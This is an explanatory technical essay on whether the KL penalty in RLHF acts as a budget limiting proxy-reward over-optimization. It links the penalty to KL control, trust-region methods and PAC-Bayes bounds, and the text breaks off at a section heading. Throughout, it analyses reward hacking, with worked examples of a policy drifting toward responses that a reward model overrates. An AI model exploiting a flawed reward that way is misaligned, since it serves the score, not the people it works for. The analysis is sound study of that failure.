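# PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds as limits on proxy optimization

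## What is a KL penalty, and what would it mean to treat it as a budget?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human judgments. People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. Because the score only approximates what people want, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the version they started with. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF and mentions much research into how to use a "KL budget".

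The same divergence appears in PAC-Bayes bounds from learning theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limit how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on the data it learned from. The limit loosens as the learner's distribution over predictors moves further, in KL, from a distribution fixed in advance. Whether the penalty in RLHF similarly caps the damage that an imperfect score can do depends on what exactly the penalty controls.

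### Policies, rewards and divergence

A policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. Divergence during training is measured from a fixed reference policy, π0, which is usually the pretrained model or a version of it further trained on example answers.

The true reward, r, is the value the designers care about. Nobody can compute it for every response, so experiments often use a stronger "gold" reward model in its place. The proxy reward, r̂, is the score that training raises, and the proxy error is the difference e = r̂ − r, which is positive when the score overrates a response. Over-optimization occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized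 model earns a higher proxy reward even on new prompts, while its true reward falls.

The KL divergence of π from π0 is an average over the responses y that π produces:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Alquier (2021) shows in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that, for a policy that always gives the same response, the divergence is the logarithm of one over that response's reference probability. If the reference produces a response 1% of the time, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

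The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. KL(π‖π0) is an average over responses from the new policy π, so it is large when π often gives responses that the reference policy π0 rarely gives, and infinite if π ever gives a response that π0 never gives. It increases comparatively little when π drops a response that π0 often gives. KL(π0‖π) averages over the reference policy's responses instead, so dropping a common response makes it very large. RLHF ordinarily penalizes KL(π‖π0), and "KL" below refers to that direction.

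### The objective and its exact solution

Training with a KL penalty of weight β looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0).

If β were zero, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response (or share it among ties). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. With a positive β the optimum is a whole distribution, and it has an exact formula. Define the tilted policy as the reference reweighted by the exponential of the proxy reward:

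π_β(y) = π0(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π0[exp(r̂/β)].

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂ = β·log(π_β/π0) + β·log Z. Put this expression for r̂ into J, and the log π0 terms cancel:

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same identity for whole trajectories. Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise. The tilted policy π_β is therefore the unique optimum, with an objective value of β·log Z. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π_β as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence.

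### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A is bland and useless, B is a good answer, and C is a string of odd tokens that the reward model overrates (Lambert gives repeated rare tokens as a real example). Their reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Reweighting the reference probabilities by exp(r̂/β) gives the following policies.

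| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 2.07 | 0.31 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 2.98 | 0.01 |

At β = 1 the penalty allows a real improvement. Probability moves from A to B, and C is still fairly rare, though twelve times as common as before. By β = 0.5 most of that improvement is lost, and at β = 0.25 the policy produces almost only C. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table.

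*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out an identity: as 1/β grows, the mean of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward under the current tilted policy. The mean true reward therefore rises as long as its covariance with the proxy reward is positive. In this example, that lasts until the mean proxy reward reaches 1, the score of the good answer, B. This happens near β = 0.84, at a KL divergence of about half a nat, where the mean true reward peaks at just under 0.475. Past that point, the mean proxy reward exceeds B's score, so further tilting takes probability away from B.

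### The inequality behind the bounds

The algebra that produced the tilted policy also produces an inequality. Set β = 1 and replace r̂ by an arbitrary function f of the response. The identity for J becomes

E_π[f] − KL(π‖π0) = log E_π0[exp(f)] − KL(π‖π_f),

where π_f is the reference tilted by exp(f). The last divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

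E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(f)].

This is the Donsker-Varadhan change-of-measure inequality. It bounds an average under one distribution, π, using facts about another, π0, and the divergence between them. It holds for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at f, with equality when π is π_f. Alquier credits Kullback with the finite case and Donsker and Varadhan with the general one. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) calls the underlying formula a cornerstone of PAC-Bayesian and information-theoretic analysis.

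Alquier states the result for bounded f, but a weaker condition is enough. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) assumes only that E_π0[exp(f)] is finite. If that average is infinite, the right-hand side is also infinite, so the inequality still holds but gives no useful bound.

In the three-response example, let f be the proxy error, which is 3 for C and 0 otherwise. The second term is then log(0.99 + 0.01·exp(3)), or about 0.17. At β = 1 the KL is 0.30, so the inequality limits the mean error to 0.47. The actual mean error is 0.36. The bound is loose because the policy is tilted toward high proxy reward, which moved some probability to B, where the proxy is right.

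### A price and a limit

In a KL penalty, the coefficient β "prices movement away from the reference distribution" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A budget instead sets a fixed limit, KL(π‖π0) ≤ K, and allows any policy that satisfies it.

For a given reward, a KL penalty and a KL limit lead to the same family of solutions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that if developers maximize the proxy reward under a binding KL limit, the best policy is again a tilted one, with a Lagrange multiplier in the role of β. In the example, a limit of 1 nat gives the tilted policy with β of about 0.67.

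The β that corresponds to a given K depends on the reward, though. Doubling all three proxy rewards while keeping β at 1 gives exactly the β = 0.5 row of the table, with a KL of 2.2 nats instead of 0.30. Rescaling the reward to a standard variance under the reference does not fully fix this. By an identity in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, as λ = 1/β increases, the KL of the tilted policy grows at a rate of λ times the variance of the proxy reward under the tilted policy, not under the reference. A reward with a few rare, very high scores can have a small variance under the reference and a much larger one once tilting makes those scores common.

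Something weaker does follow from β alone. The optimum must do at least as well on J as the reference itself, whose KL is zero, so

β·KL(π_β‖π0) ≤ E_π_β[r̂] − E_π0[r̂].

If the proxy rewards span a range R, the right-hand side is at most R, so the KL is at most R/β. The argument holds for any policy that beats the reference on J, so it also covers training that stops short of the optimum. For the exact optimum, the variance identity adds a second limit, R²/(8β²), because a quantity with range R has variance at most R²/4. This second limit is tighter when β is larger than R/8. In the example, with R = 3 and β = 1, the limits are 3 nats and about 1.1 nats, while the actual KL is 0.30 nats. The limits can be far looser at the settings people use. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one of their summarizers with β = 0.03. At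 that setting, even a reward range of 3 gives a limit of 100 nats.

Setting β does not determine the final KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for a model that wrote vivid descriptions and 10 nats for one that wrote cheerful continuations. This is an attempt to treat the KL as a budget, although the controller cannot guarantee that the KL stays within the target.

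### What the number adds up

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training code usually computes KL token by token. The chain rule connects the two scales. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of π/π0 for the whole response is a sum of logarithms, one per token. Averaging gives

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|y_<t) ‖ π0(·|y_<t) ) ],

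where y_<t is the text before token t. In words, the KL of a response is the expected sum of its per-token KLs. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, stress that the preceding text must come from π. Per-token divergences measured along text from the reference add up to something else.

Under this rule, any KL budget depends on the length of the response. Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats covered continuations of about 24 tokens, or roughly 0.4 nats per token. *Pixelis* (2026), on training a model to reason about images, holds the per-token KL between 0.10 and 0.20, with a target of 0.15. At that target, a 24-token response would use 3.6 nats, but a 1,000-token response would use about 150. A per-token limit therefore sets a budget for the whole response only if the length is also limited. Below, K refers to the whole response unless stated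 otherwise.

Averaging over prompts similarly hides variation. The constraint that corresponds to the usual penalty limits the mean KL across prompts, as in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A mean of 1 nat over 100 prompts could come from a KL of 100 nats on one prompt and zero on the other 99.

### The budget reading as a claim

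KL also doesn't distinguish between good and bad movement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point by separating how far a policy moves from which directions it moves in. In the three-response example, a policy that always gave the good answer B would have a KL of log(1/0.29), about 1.24 nats, and a true reward of 1. The policy that maximizes the proxy within the same 1.24 nats has a true reward of 0.43. So staying within a KL budget doesn't guarantee a good result, though it might rule out a very bad one.

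The promise has a respectable basis. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the general principle that a relative-entropy budget (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence) determines how far a change of distribution can move a mean. Apply the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to the proxy error, multiplied by any positive number λ, and for every policy within the budget

E_π[e] ≤ ( K + log E_π0[exp(λe)] ) / λ.

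*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the absolute-error version of this inequality to argue that measured KL is a sensible indicator of how unreliable the proxy has become. It treats the logarithmic term as a constant because that term depends on the reference and does not change with the policy. The paper also describes KL regularization as a last-resort hedge that limits how much damage the proxy can do but does not fix the proxy.

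This constant can still be large, and it depends on the true reward, which nobody observes in full. In the example, the error is bounded and occurs in only one in a hundred of the reference's responses, yet 0.30 nats were enough to raise the mean error from 0.03 to 0.36. Treating the penalty as a budget means claiming that a small K guarantees little damage from proxy error, even in cases like this.

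## Where did the KL penalty come from, and what was it for?

Control theorists arrived at the KL penalty formula in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before RLHF, because it made a hard computation easy. Later researchers used it to keep learning stable, to keep generated text fluent and varied, and to limit the harm from a reward they did not trust. Only the last of these uses treats the penalty as a budget.

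### A cost that makes control problems linear

Control theory studies how to steer a partly random system, such as a robot arm, at the lowest total cost. Its central quantity is the cost-to-go, v(x), the expected future cost from state x if every later choice is optimal. The cost-to-go obeys the Bellman equation, which says that v(x) equals the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go of the next state, minimized over the available actions. The minimization makes the equation nonlinear, and solving it usually means searching over actions in every state.

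Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, removed the search by changing what counts as an action. Left alone, the system moves from x to x′ with probability p(x′|x), its passive dynamics. The controller picks new probabilities u(x′|x) directly, and pays a state cost q(x) plus the KL divergence of u from p. The Bellman equation becomes

v(x) = min_u { q(x) + E_u[ log(u/p) + v(x′) ] }.

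Now define z = exp(−v). The expectation inside the braces equals E_u[log(u/(p·z))]. It is smallest when u is proportional to p·z, for the same reason that the tilted policy is optimal under a KL penalty, and its smallest value is −log Σ p·z. Putting that back into the equation and taking exponentials gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ_x′ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The minimum has gone, and the equation is linear in z.

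Take a system with two states, "waiting" and "done". Each step spent waiting costs 1. Left alone, the system moves to "done" with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps waiting. Once it is done there are no more costs, so v = 0 and z = 1 there. The equation for the waiting state is

z = e⁻¹ · (0.9z + 0.1),

which gives z = 0.055 and v = 2.90. The best probability of moving to "done" is 0.1/(0.9·0.055 + 0.1), or about 0.67. Doing nothing would cost 10 on average. Forcing the move at once would cost 1 for the step and log 10 for the KL, 3.30 in all. The optimum lies in between, and finding it took one linear equation.

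Todorov interprets the KL cost as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price of log(u/p) on every possible next state, then pays the price of the one that occurs. In the example, the controller pays 1.90 if it moves to "done" and receives 1 if it waits another step, so it pays 0.94 per step on average.

In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) estimated shortest-path lengths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times as fast as standard dynamic programming. Rounding the estimates down gave the exact lengths.

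Kappen had found a similar simplification for continuous motion in 2005. Kappen (2008), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a system subject to random noise, where the cost of control grows with the square of the force applied. If the cost of control in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise in that direction, a logarithmic change of variable makes the governing equation linear. Its solution is an average over random, uncontrolled paths, each weighted by exp(−cost/λ), so a computer can estimate it by simulation. The constant λ, which is the product of the noise level and the weight on the control cost, acts as a temperature. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, writes that the approach is significant because it makes efficient computational methods possible.

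Todorov showed that over a short time step, Kappen's quadratic cost equals the KL divergence between the controlled and the uncontrolled motion. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then called both the quadratic and KL versions "KL control". In their formulation, the best distribution over whole trajectories is the uncontrolled one multiplied by exp(−total cost) and normalized. This is the tilted policy of RLHF with β = 1 and reward equal to minus cost.

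All of these derivations assume the cost function is correct. They include the KL term because it makes the problem solvable, and the reference is whatever the system does when nobody intervenes.

### Limits on a single update

Reinforcement learning introduced a different reference. A learning algorithm typically runs its current policy, estimates from the results which actions did well, updates the policy and repeats. Those estimates describe the situations the current policy encounters, so they can be badly wrong for a policy that behaves very differently.

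*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) limits the KL divergence between the new policy's state-action distribution and the one observed in the data. The limit is meant to prevent two failures. If an update switches to the best action seen so far, exploration stops and the policy settles too early on a mediocre solution. An update based only on estimated returns will also avoid any state where the learner has tried only bad actions. The solution to the constrained problem is again an exponential reweighting, this time of the observed distribution, with a temperature that the algorithm computes from the limit.

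The second failure resembles proxy exploitation, since the estimated return is a proxy that becomes less accurate farther from the data. But the limit applies only to a single update, and the next update starts from fresh data.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), proved a guarantee for such updates. Let η be a policy's true expected return, and let L be an estimate of the new policy's return that assumes it visits the same states as the old one. Then

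η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max_s KL(old‖new), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and ε is the largest advantage, the most by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average in that state. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old policy's return must improve the true return.

But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the constant C is 39,600, while L can exceed the old return by at most ε/(1−γ) = 100. So the bound cannot guarantee improvement for any update with a KL above about 0.0025 nats in even one state. Schulman and colleagues note that a penalty this large would make the steps very small. They replaced it with a fixed limit on the KL averaged over states. This gives up the guarantee, and they support the choice with experiments.

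Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that later became standard in RLHF, came from an attempt to get the same stability with less computation. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested a KL penalty with an adjustable weight, β. After each update, the algorithm halved β if the measured KL was less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubled it if the KL was more than 1.5 times the target. They also tested clipping, which doesn't use KL. With clipping, once an action's probability has changed by more than about 20% in the direction that increases the objective, changing it further doesn't increase the objective any more.

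Clipping did better than a KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best adjustable KL penalty 0.74, and the best fixed KL penalty 0.72. With no restraint on each update, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random.

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, preferred a hard KL limit to a penalty because rewards and KL have no common scale, which makes the penalty's weight hard to choose. They also measured KL from the new policy to the old, the opposite direction from TRPO and PPO. The direction makes no difference to the improvement guarantee. As *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the proof uses total variation (half the summed absolute differences in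 probability), which KL bounds in either direction.

A limit of this kind doesn't cap the total change in the policy. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) treats relative entropy policy search as a form of mirror descent, a standard optimization method, and concludes that it converges to the optimal policy, however far that is from the starting policy.

The earlier example with a bland, a good and an overrated response shows how this happens. Suppose we start from the reference and apply four updates, each with a penalty of β = 1 measured from the previous policy. Each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̂), so together they multiply them by exp(4r̂), the same as a single update from the reference with β = 0.25. The largest step is 0.67 nats and the four steps total 1.3 nats, but the final policy is 4.5 nats from the reference and gives the overrated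 response 99% of the time.

### A fixed reference

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, combined KL control with a pretrained generative model. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on music theory rules. The objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. Maximizing this is the same as using a KL penalty with β = c. They also applied the method to generating drug-like molecules.

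They kept the network close to the frozen copy to preserve what it had learned from data beyond the rules of music theory, and to keep its output varied. They also argued that hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted. Earlier work had used pretraining mainly as a starting point, which reinforcement learning could then overwrite.

The first two aims correspond to two parts of the formula:

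−KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log π0] + H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's responses are. The first part favors output that the reference considers likely. The simplest method that Jaques and colleagues tested adds only this part to the reward, and its optimum always picks the same next note in the same situation. Adding the entropy makes the optimum a distribution.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the fixed reference to RLHF in 2019, and they too used the penalty for several purposes. It encouraged variety, as an entropy bonus would, and kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because the people comparing continuations judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

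In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the KL from a model already trained on example summaries. They again cited variety as a reason for the penalty, along with the need to avoid outputs too unlike those the reward model had seen in training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that their per-token penalty was meant to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

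Using the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is valid is an early form of the budget reading. This use assumes that the reward model's errors are small near the reference and grow with distance, and that KL is a suitable measure of distance. The penalty's other uses need neither assumption. For example, a penalty that keeps text on topic supplies something the reward leaves out, and reading the text shows whether it worked. The penalty did not preserve everything the InstructGPT developers wanted to keep. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that they added a separate term, based on the original pretraining text, to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

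### A controller for β

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL near a target descends from PPO's adjustable penalty. It computes the relative error of the measured KL, clips it, and multiplies β accordingly:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ), β ← β·(1 + 0.1·e).

With a target of 6 nats, a measured KL of 6.6 gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A measured KL of 9 gives a relative error of 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, doubling β takes 35 updates, whereas PPO's rule can double it in one. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same formula with twice the gain.

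The reference policy determines what such a rule limits. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps PPO's halving and doubling of β, with a default target of 0.02 nats from the previous policy, which regulates the size of each step. *PowerGenie* (2026), on designing power converters, regulates total drift by adjusting β to hold the KL from a frozen supervised model near a target. Only the frozen reference gives something close to a limit on drift over a whole training run.

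### β as the strength of evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalized training as variational inference, a method for approximating a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. This is an alternative to reading β as the amount of reward needed to offset each unit of KL divergence. The distribution being approximated is the tilted policy, which they treat as a Bayesian posterior, and raising the training objective improves the approximation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had already used the same mathematics for robot control, where the "evidence" is that the task succeeded.

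Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without the KL term makes a language model degenerate. Generative distributional control, which trains a model toward a target distribution by minimizing the KL in the opposite direction, performs comparably to the penalized method even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

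On this account, β sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence, so it helps define the target rather than just penalizing movement away from the starting policy. In the three-response example, the overrated response scores 3 points more than the bland one. At β = 1, this multiplies its odds against the bland response by e³, or about 20. At β = 0.25, the factor is e¹², or about 160,000, which is what Bayes' rule would give if four independent judges had each reported the same 3-point advantage. But there is only one reward model, so if it is wrong about a response, setting β to 0.25 means counting the same mistake four times.

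The Bayesian account explains well why the penalty preserves fluency and variety, because a posterior keeps whatever the evidence doesn't contradict, but it doesn't limit proxy error. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail: choosing the wrong target and approximating the target badly. An exploitable reward model is a failure of the first kind, so even perfect inference would reproduce it. They acknowledge that their account so far gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

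### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now train models on preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the tilted policy to express the reward as β·log(π/π0) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's probabilities can replace the reward model. Training adjusts these probabilities until they predict which response people preferred.

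β survives in DPO, but nothing in the procedure measures or limits the KL. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time. The usual preference model translates this into a reward gap of 1. At β = 0.1, a policy that fits the preference exactly must change the odds between the two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to the reference. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses, so both could become less likely. Lambert describes a common remedy, an extra term that keeps the preferred response likely in absolute terms.

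Developers of reasoning models have moved further away from the penalty. They often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores frequently come from a program that checks the answer rather than from a reward model. GRPO can include both PPO's clipping, which restrains each update, and a KL penalty to a fixed reference, but Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with no KL penalty (β = 0), the reward rose over about a million sampled answers, while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert considers healthy.

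Developers are also dropping the penalty when they train agents that use tools over many steps. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works through a command line, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets β to zero. The instabilities they saw grew worse beyond ten turns of interaction and were absent below five.

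Lambert attributes the instability mainly to drift from the policy that generated the training samples, which in large systems can be several updates old or run on slightly different software. Several 2026 methods therefore exclude tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Limiting this drift was the trust region's old purpose, and developers have kept it while dropping the fixed reference. However, the open-source training code open-instruct still applies a fixed-reference penalty with β = 0.05.

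A run with β = 0 may still end close to where it began. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to reach one close to the original in KL. This tendency doesn't limit how far the policy can move.

Lambert attributes the shift to checkable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This fits the idea that distrust of the reward model was a main reason for the fixed-reference penalty. But the GLM-5 team dropped the penalty for speed, and TMax traded some protection against collapse for higher reward, so dropping it is weak evidence that proxy error has stopped mattering. A checking program can also accept wrong answers, and with β = 0 nothing in the objective restrains a policy from producing more of them.

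## What does a PAC-Bayes bound guarantee?

Choosing a predictor by its score on a limited set of examples resembles training against a proxy, because the score stands in for performance on new examples. This favors predictors whose scores are partly due to luck. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how misleading the scores can be, and the limit depends on a KL divergence.

### Sample loss and true loss

A hypothesis, h, is a candidate predictor, such as a spam filter with particular settings. Its loss on an example is a number from 0 to 1, often 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The sample loss, L̂(h), is its average loss over n examples. The true loss, L(h), is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The generalization error is L(h) − L̂(h).

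For one hypothesis picked before anyone sees the examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance (the square-root term) is 0.012. But the bound does not cover a hypothesis chosen because it scored well on those examples. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, at least one will almost certainly get nine or more right, and that person's next guesses will be no better than anyone else's.

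With 1,000 hypotheses, one remedy is to add up the chances that the bound fails for each one. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(1000/δ) and raises the allowance to 0.022. But the method works only for a finite list and treats every hypothesis alike. Alquier describes PAC-Bayes bounds as an extension of this argument to sets of any size.

### The bound

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to distributions over hypotheses. The prior, P, is a distribution that the learner fixes before seeing the sample. The posterior, Q, is one that the learner chooses afterwards, by any method. Neither has to come from Bayes' rule, and Q can put all its probability on one hypothesis. Let L(Q) and L̂(Q) be the true and sample losses averaged over Q. If n is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every Q satisfies

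L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

McAllester proved the first bounds of this form in the late 1990s, with larger constants. The 2√n comes from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013).

If a learner picks one of 1,000 classifiers and the prior gives each a probability of 0.001, the KL is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the other logarithm is log 4000, or 8.3. The allowance is √(15.2/20,000), about 0.028. If the chosen classifier makes mistakes on 10% of the sample, its true error rate is at most 12.8%, at 95% confidence. An early McAllester bound that Alquier quotes would give an allowance of 0.045.

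The square-root bound is a simplification of a sharper result by Maurer, which bounds kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)), the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two losses. In the example, this divergence is at most 15.2/10,000. For a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample, Maurer's bound limits the true loss to 0.0015, while the square-root bound limits it to 0.028. The difference matters for neural networks, which often classify their training examples perfectly.

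### The proof

Write Δ(h) = L(h) − L̂(h), and apply the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to the function 2nΔ(h)², with hypotheses in place of responses:

E_Q[2nΔ²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(2nΔ²)].

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the left side is at least 2n(L(Q) − L̂(Q))². The last term still needs a bound. It depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q, so a single bound on it holds for every posterior at once.

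Next, average over possible samples, writing E_S for that average. Because P is the same whatever the sample turns out to be, the two expectations can change places:

E_S E_P[exp(2nΔ²)] = E_P E_S[exp(2nΔ²)].

The inner average on the right is now over random samples, with the hypothesis fixed. Maurer proves that if the examples are independent and the losses lie between 0 and 1, E_S[exp(n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)))] is at most 2√n. Pinsker's inequality says that kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)², so E_S[exp(2nΔ²)] is also at most 2√n. Maurer replaces each loss with a coin toss of the same mean, which can only increase the average, and then adds up the exact probabilities for the tosses. For coin tosses the average is also at least √n, so a sharper calculation at this step could not remove the dependence on n.

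Finally, by Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, E_P[exp(2nΔ²)] is at most 2√n/δ. Substituting this into the first inequality, dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) replaces independence with the condition that dependence between successive observations fades quickly enough. The constants in its bounds then depend on how fast it fades.

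### Why the prior cannot depend on the sample

Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so every predictor has a true loss of 0.5. A learner finds a predictor that matches all 10,000 sample labels, so its sample loss is 0. If the learner could then choose a prior that puts all its probability on that predictor, the KL would be zero and the formula would bound the true loss by 0.02.

A prior set in advance prevents this. Each hypothesis matches 10,000 coin tosses with probability 2^−10,000, so the hypotheses that fit have a total prior probability of 2^−10,000 on average. A posterior restricted to those hypotheses has a KL of at least 6,900 nats on average. The allowance is then about 0.59, which is consistent with the true loss of 0.5.

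The prior can depend on data in several ways without invalidating the bound. Alquier describes splitting the sample, using one part to construct the prior and the other to compute the bound. A learner can also prepare several priors and choose among them later, which adds a term to the bound that depends on the logarithm of their number. Another method uses the whole sample to construct the prior but limits how much any single example can change it (differential privacy), and adds a term to the bound to account for the remaining dependence.

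A PAC-Bayes guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong. Milani Fard and colleagues tested this by having a learner predict future reward for a simulated car climbing a hill. They built a prior from one version of the task and used the bound to decide how much to trust it in two others. In a similar version, relying on the prior cut the prediction error from 2.35 to 1.03. In a version with a very different reward, standard Bayesian updating from the same prior gave an error of 2.38, compared with 0.03 from the data alone. Using the bound, the learner gave the prior little weight, and the error was 0.07.

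### Catoni's version and the Gibbs posterior

Applying the same proof to λΔ instead of 2nΔ² gives a bound due to Catoni. For any λ > 0 that the learner fixes in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) ) / λ.

A larger λ reduces the KL's contribution to the bound but increases the term λ/(8n). In the example with 1,000 classifiers, the best value is about 890, and the allowance is 0.022, the same as we get by adding up the chances of failure. With λ = 100 it is 0.10, and with λ = 10,000 it is 0.13. Here the learner can find the best λ in advance, because the KL for any single classifier is log 1000. In general, the best λ depends on the posterior and therefore on the data. The usual remedy, according to Alquier, is to choose a list of values in advance and add the logarithm of its length to the KL. Catoni's later monograph,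 *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), contains a tighter version of the bound.

Only two terms of the bound depend on Q: the sample loss and KL(Q‖P)/λ. The posterior that minimizes their sum is the Gibbs posterior,

Q_λ(h) = P(h)·exp(−λL̂(h)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 890, a classifier that makes 100 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 examples gets about 7,300 times as much weight.

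The posterior that minimizes Catoni's bound has the same form as the tilted policy. Hypotheses correspond to responses, the prior to the reference policy, the negative sample loss to the proxy reward, and 1/λ to β. With these substitutions, minimizing the bound means maximizing the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Why the resemblance suggests a budget

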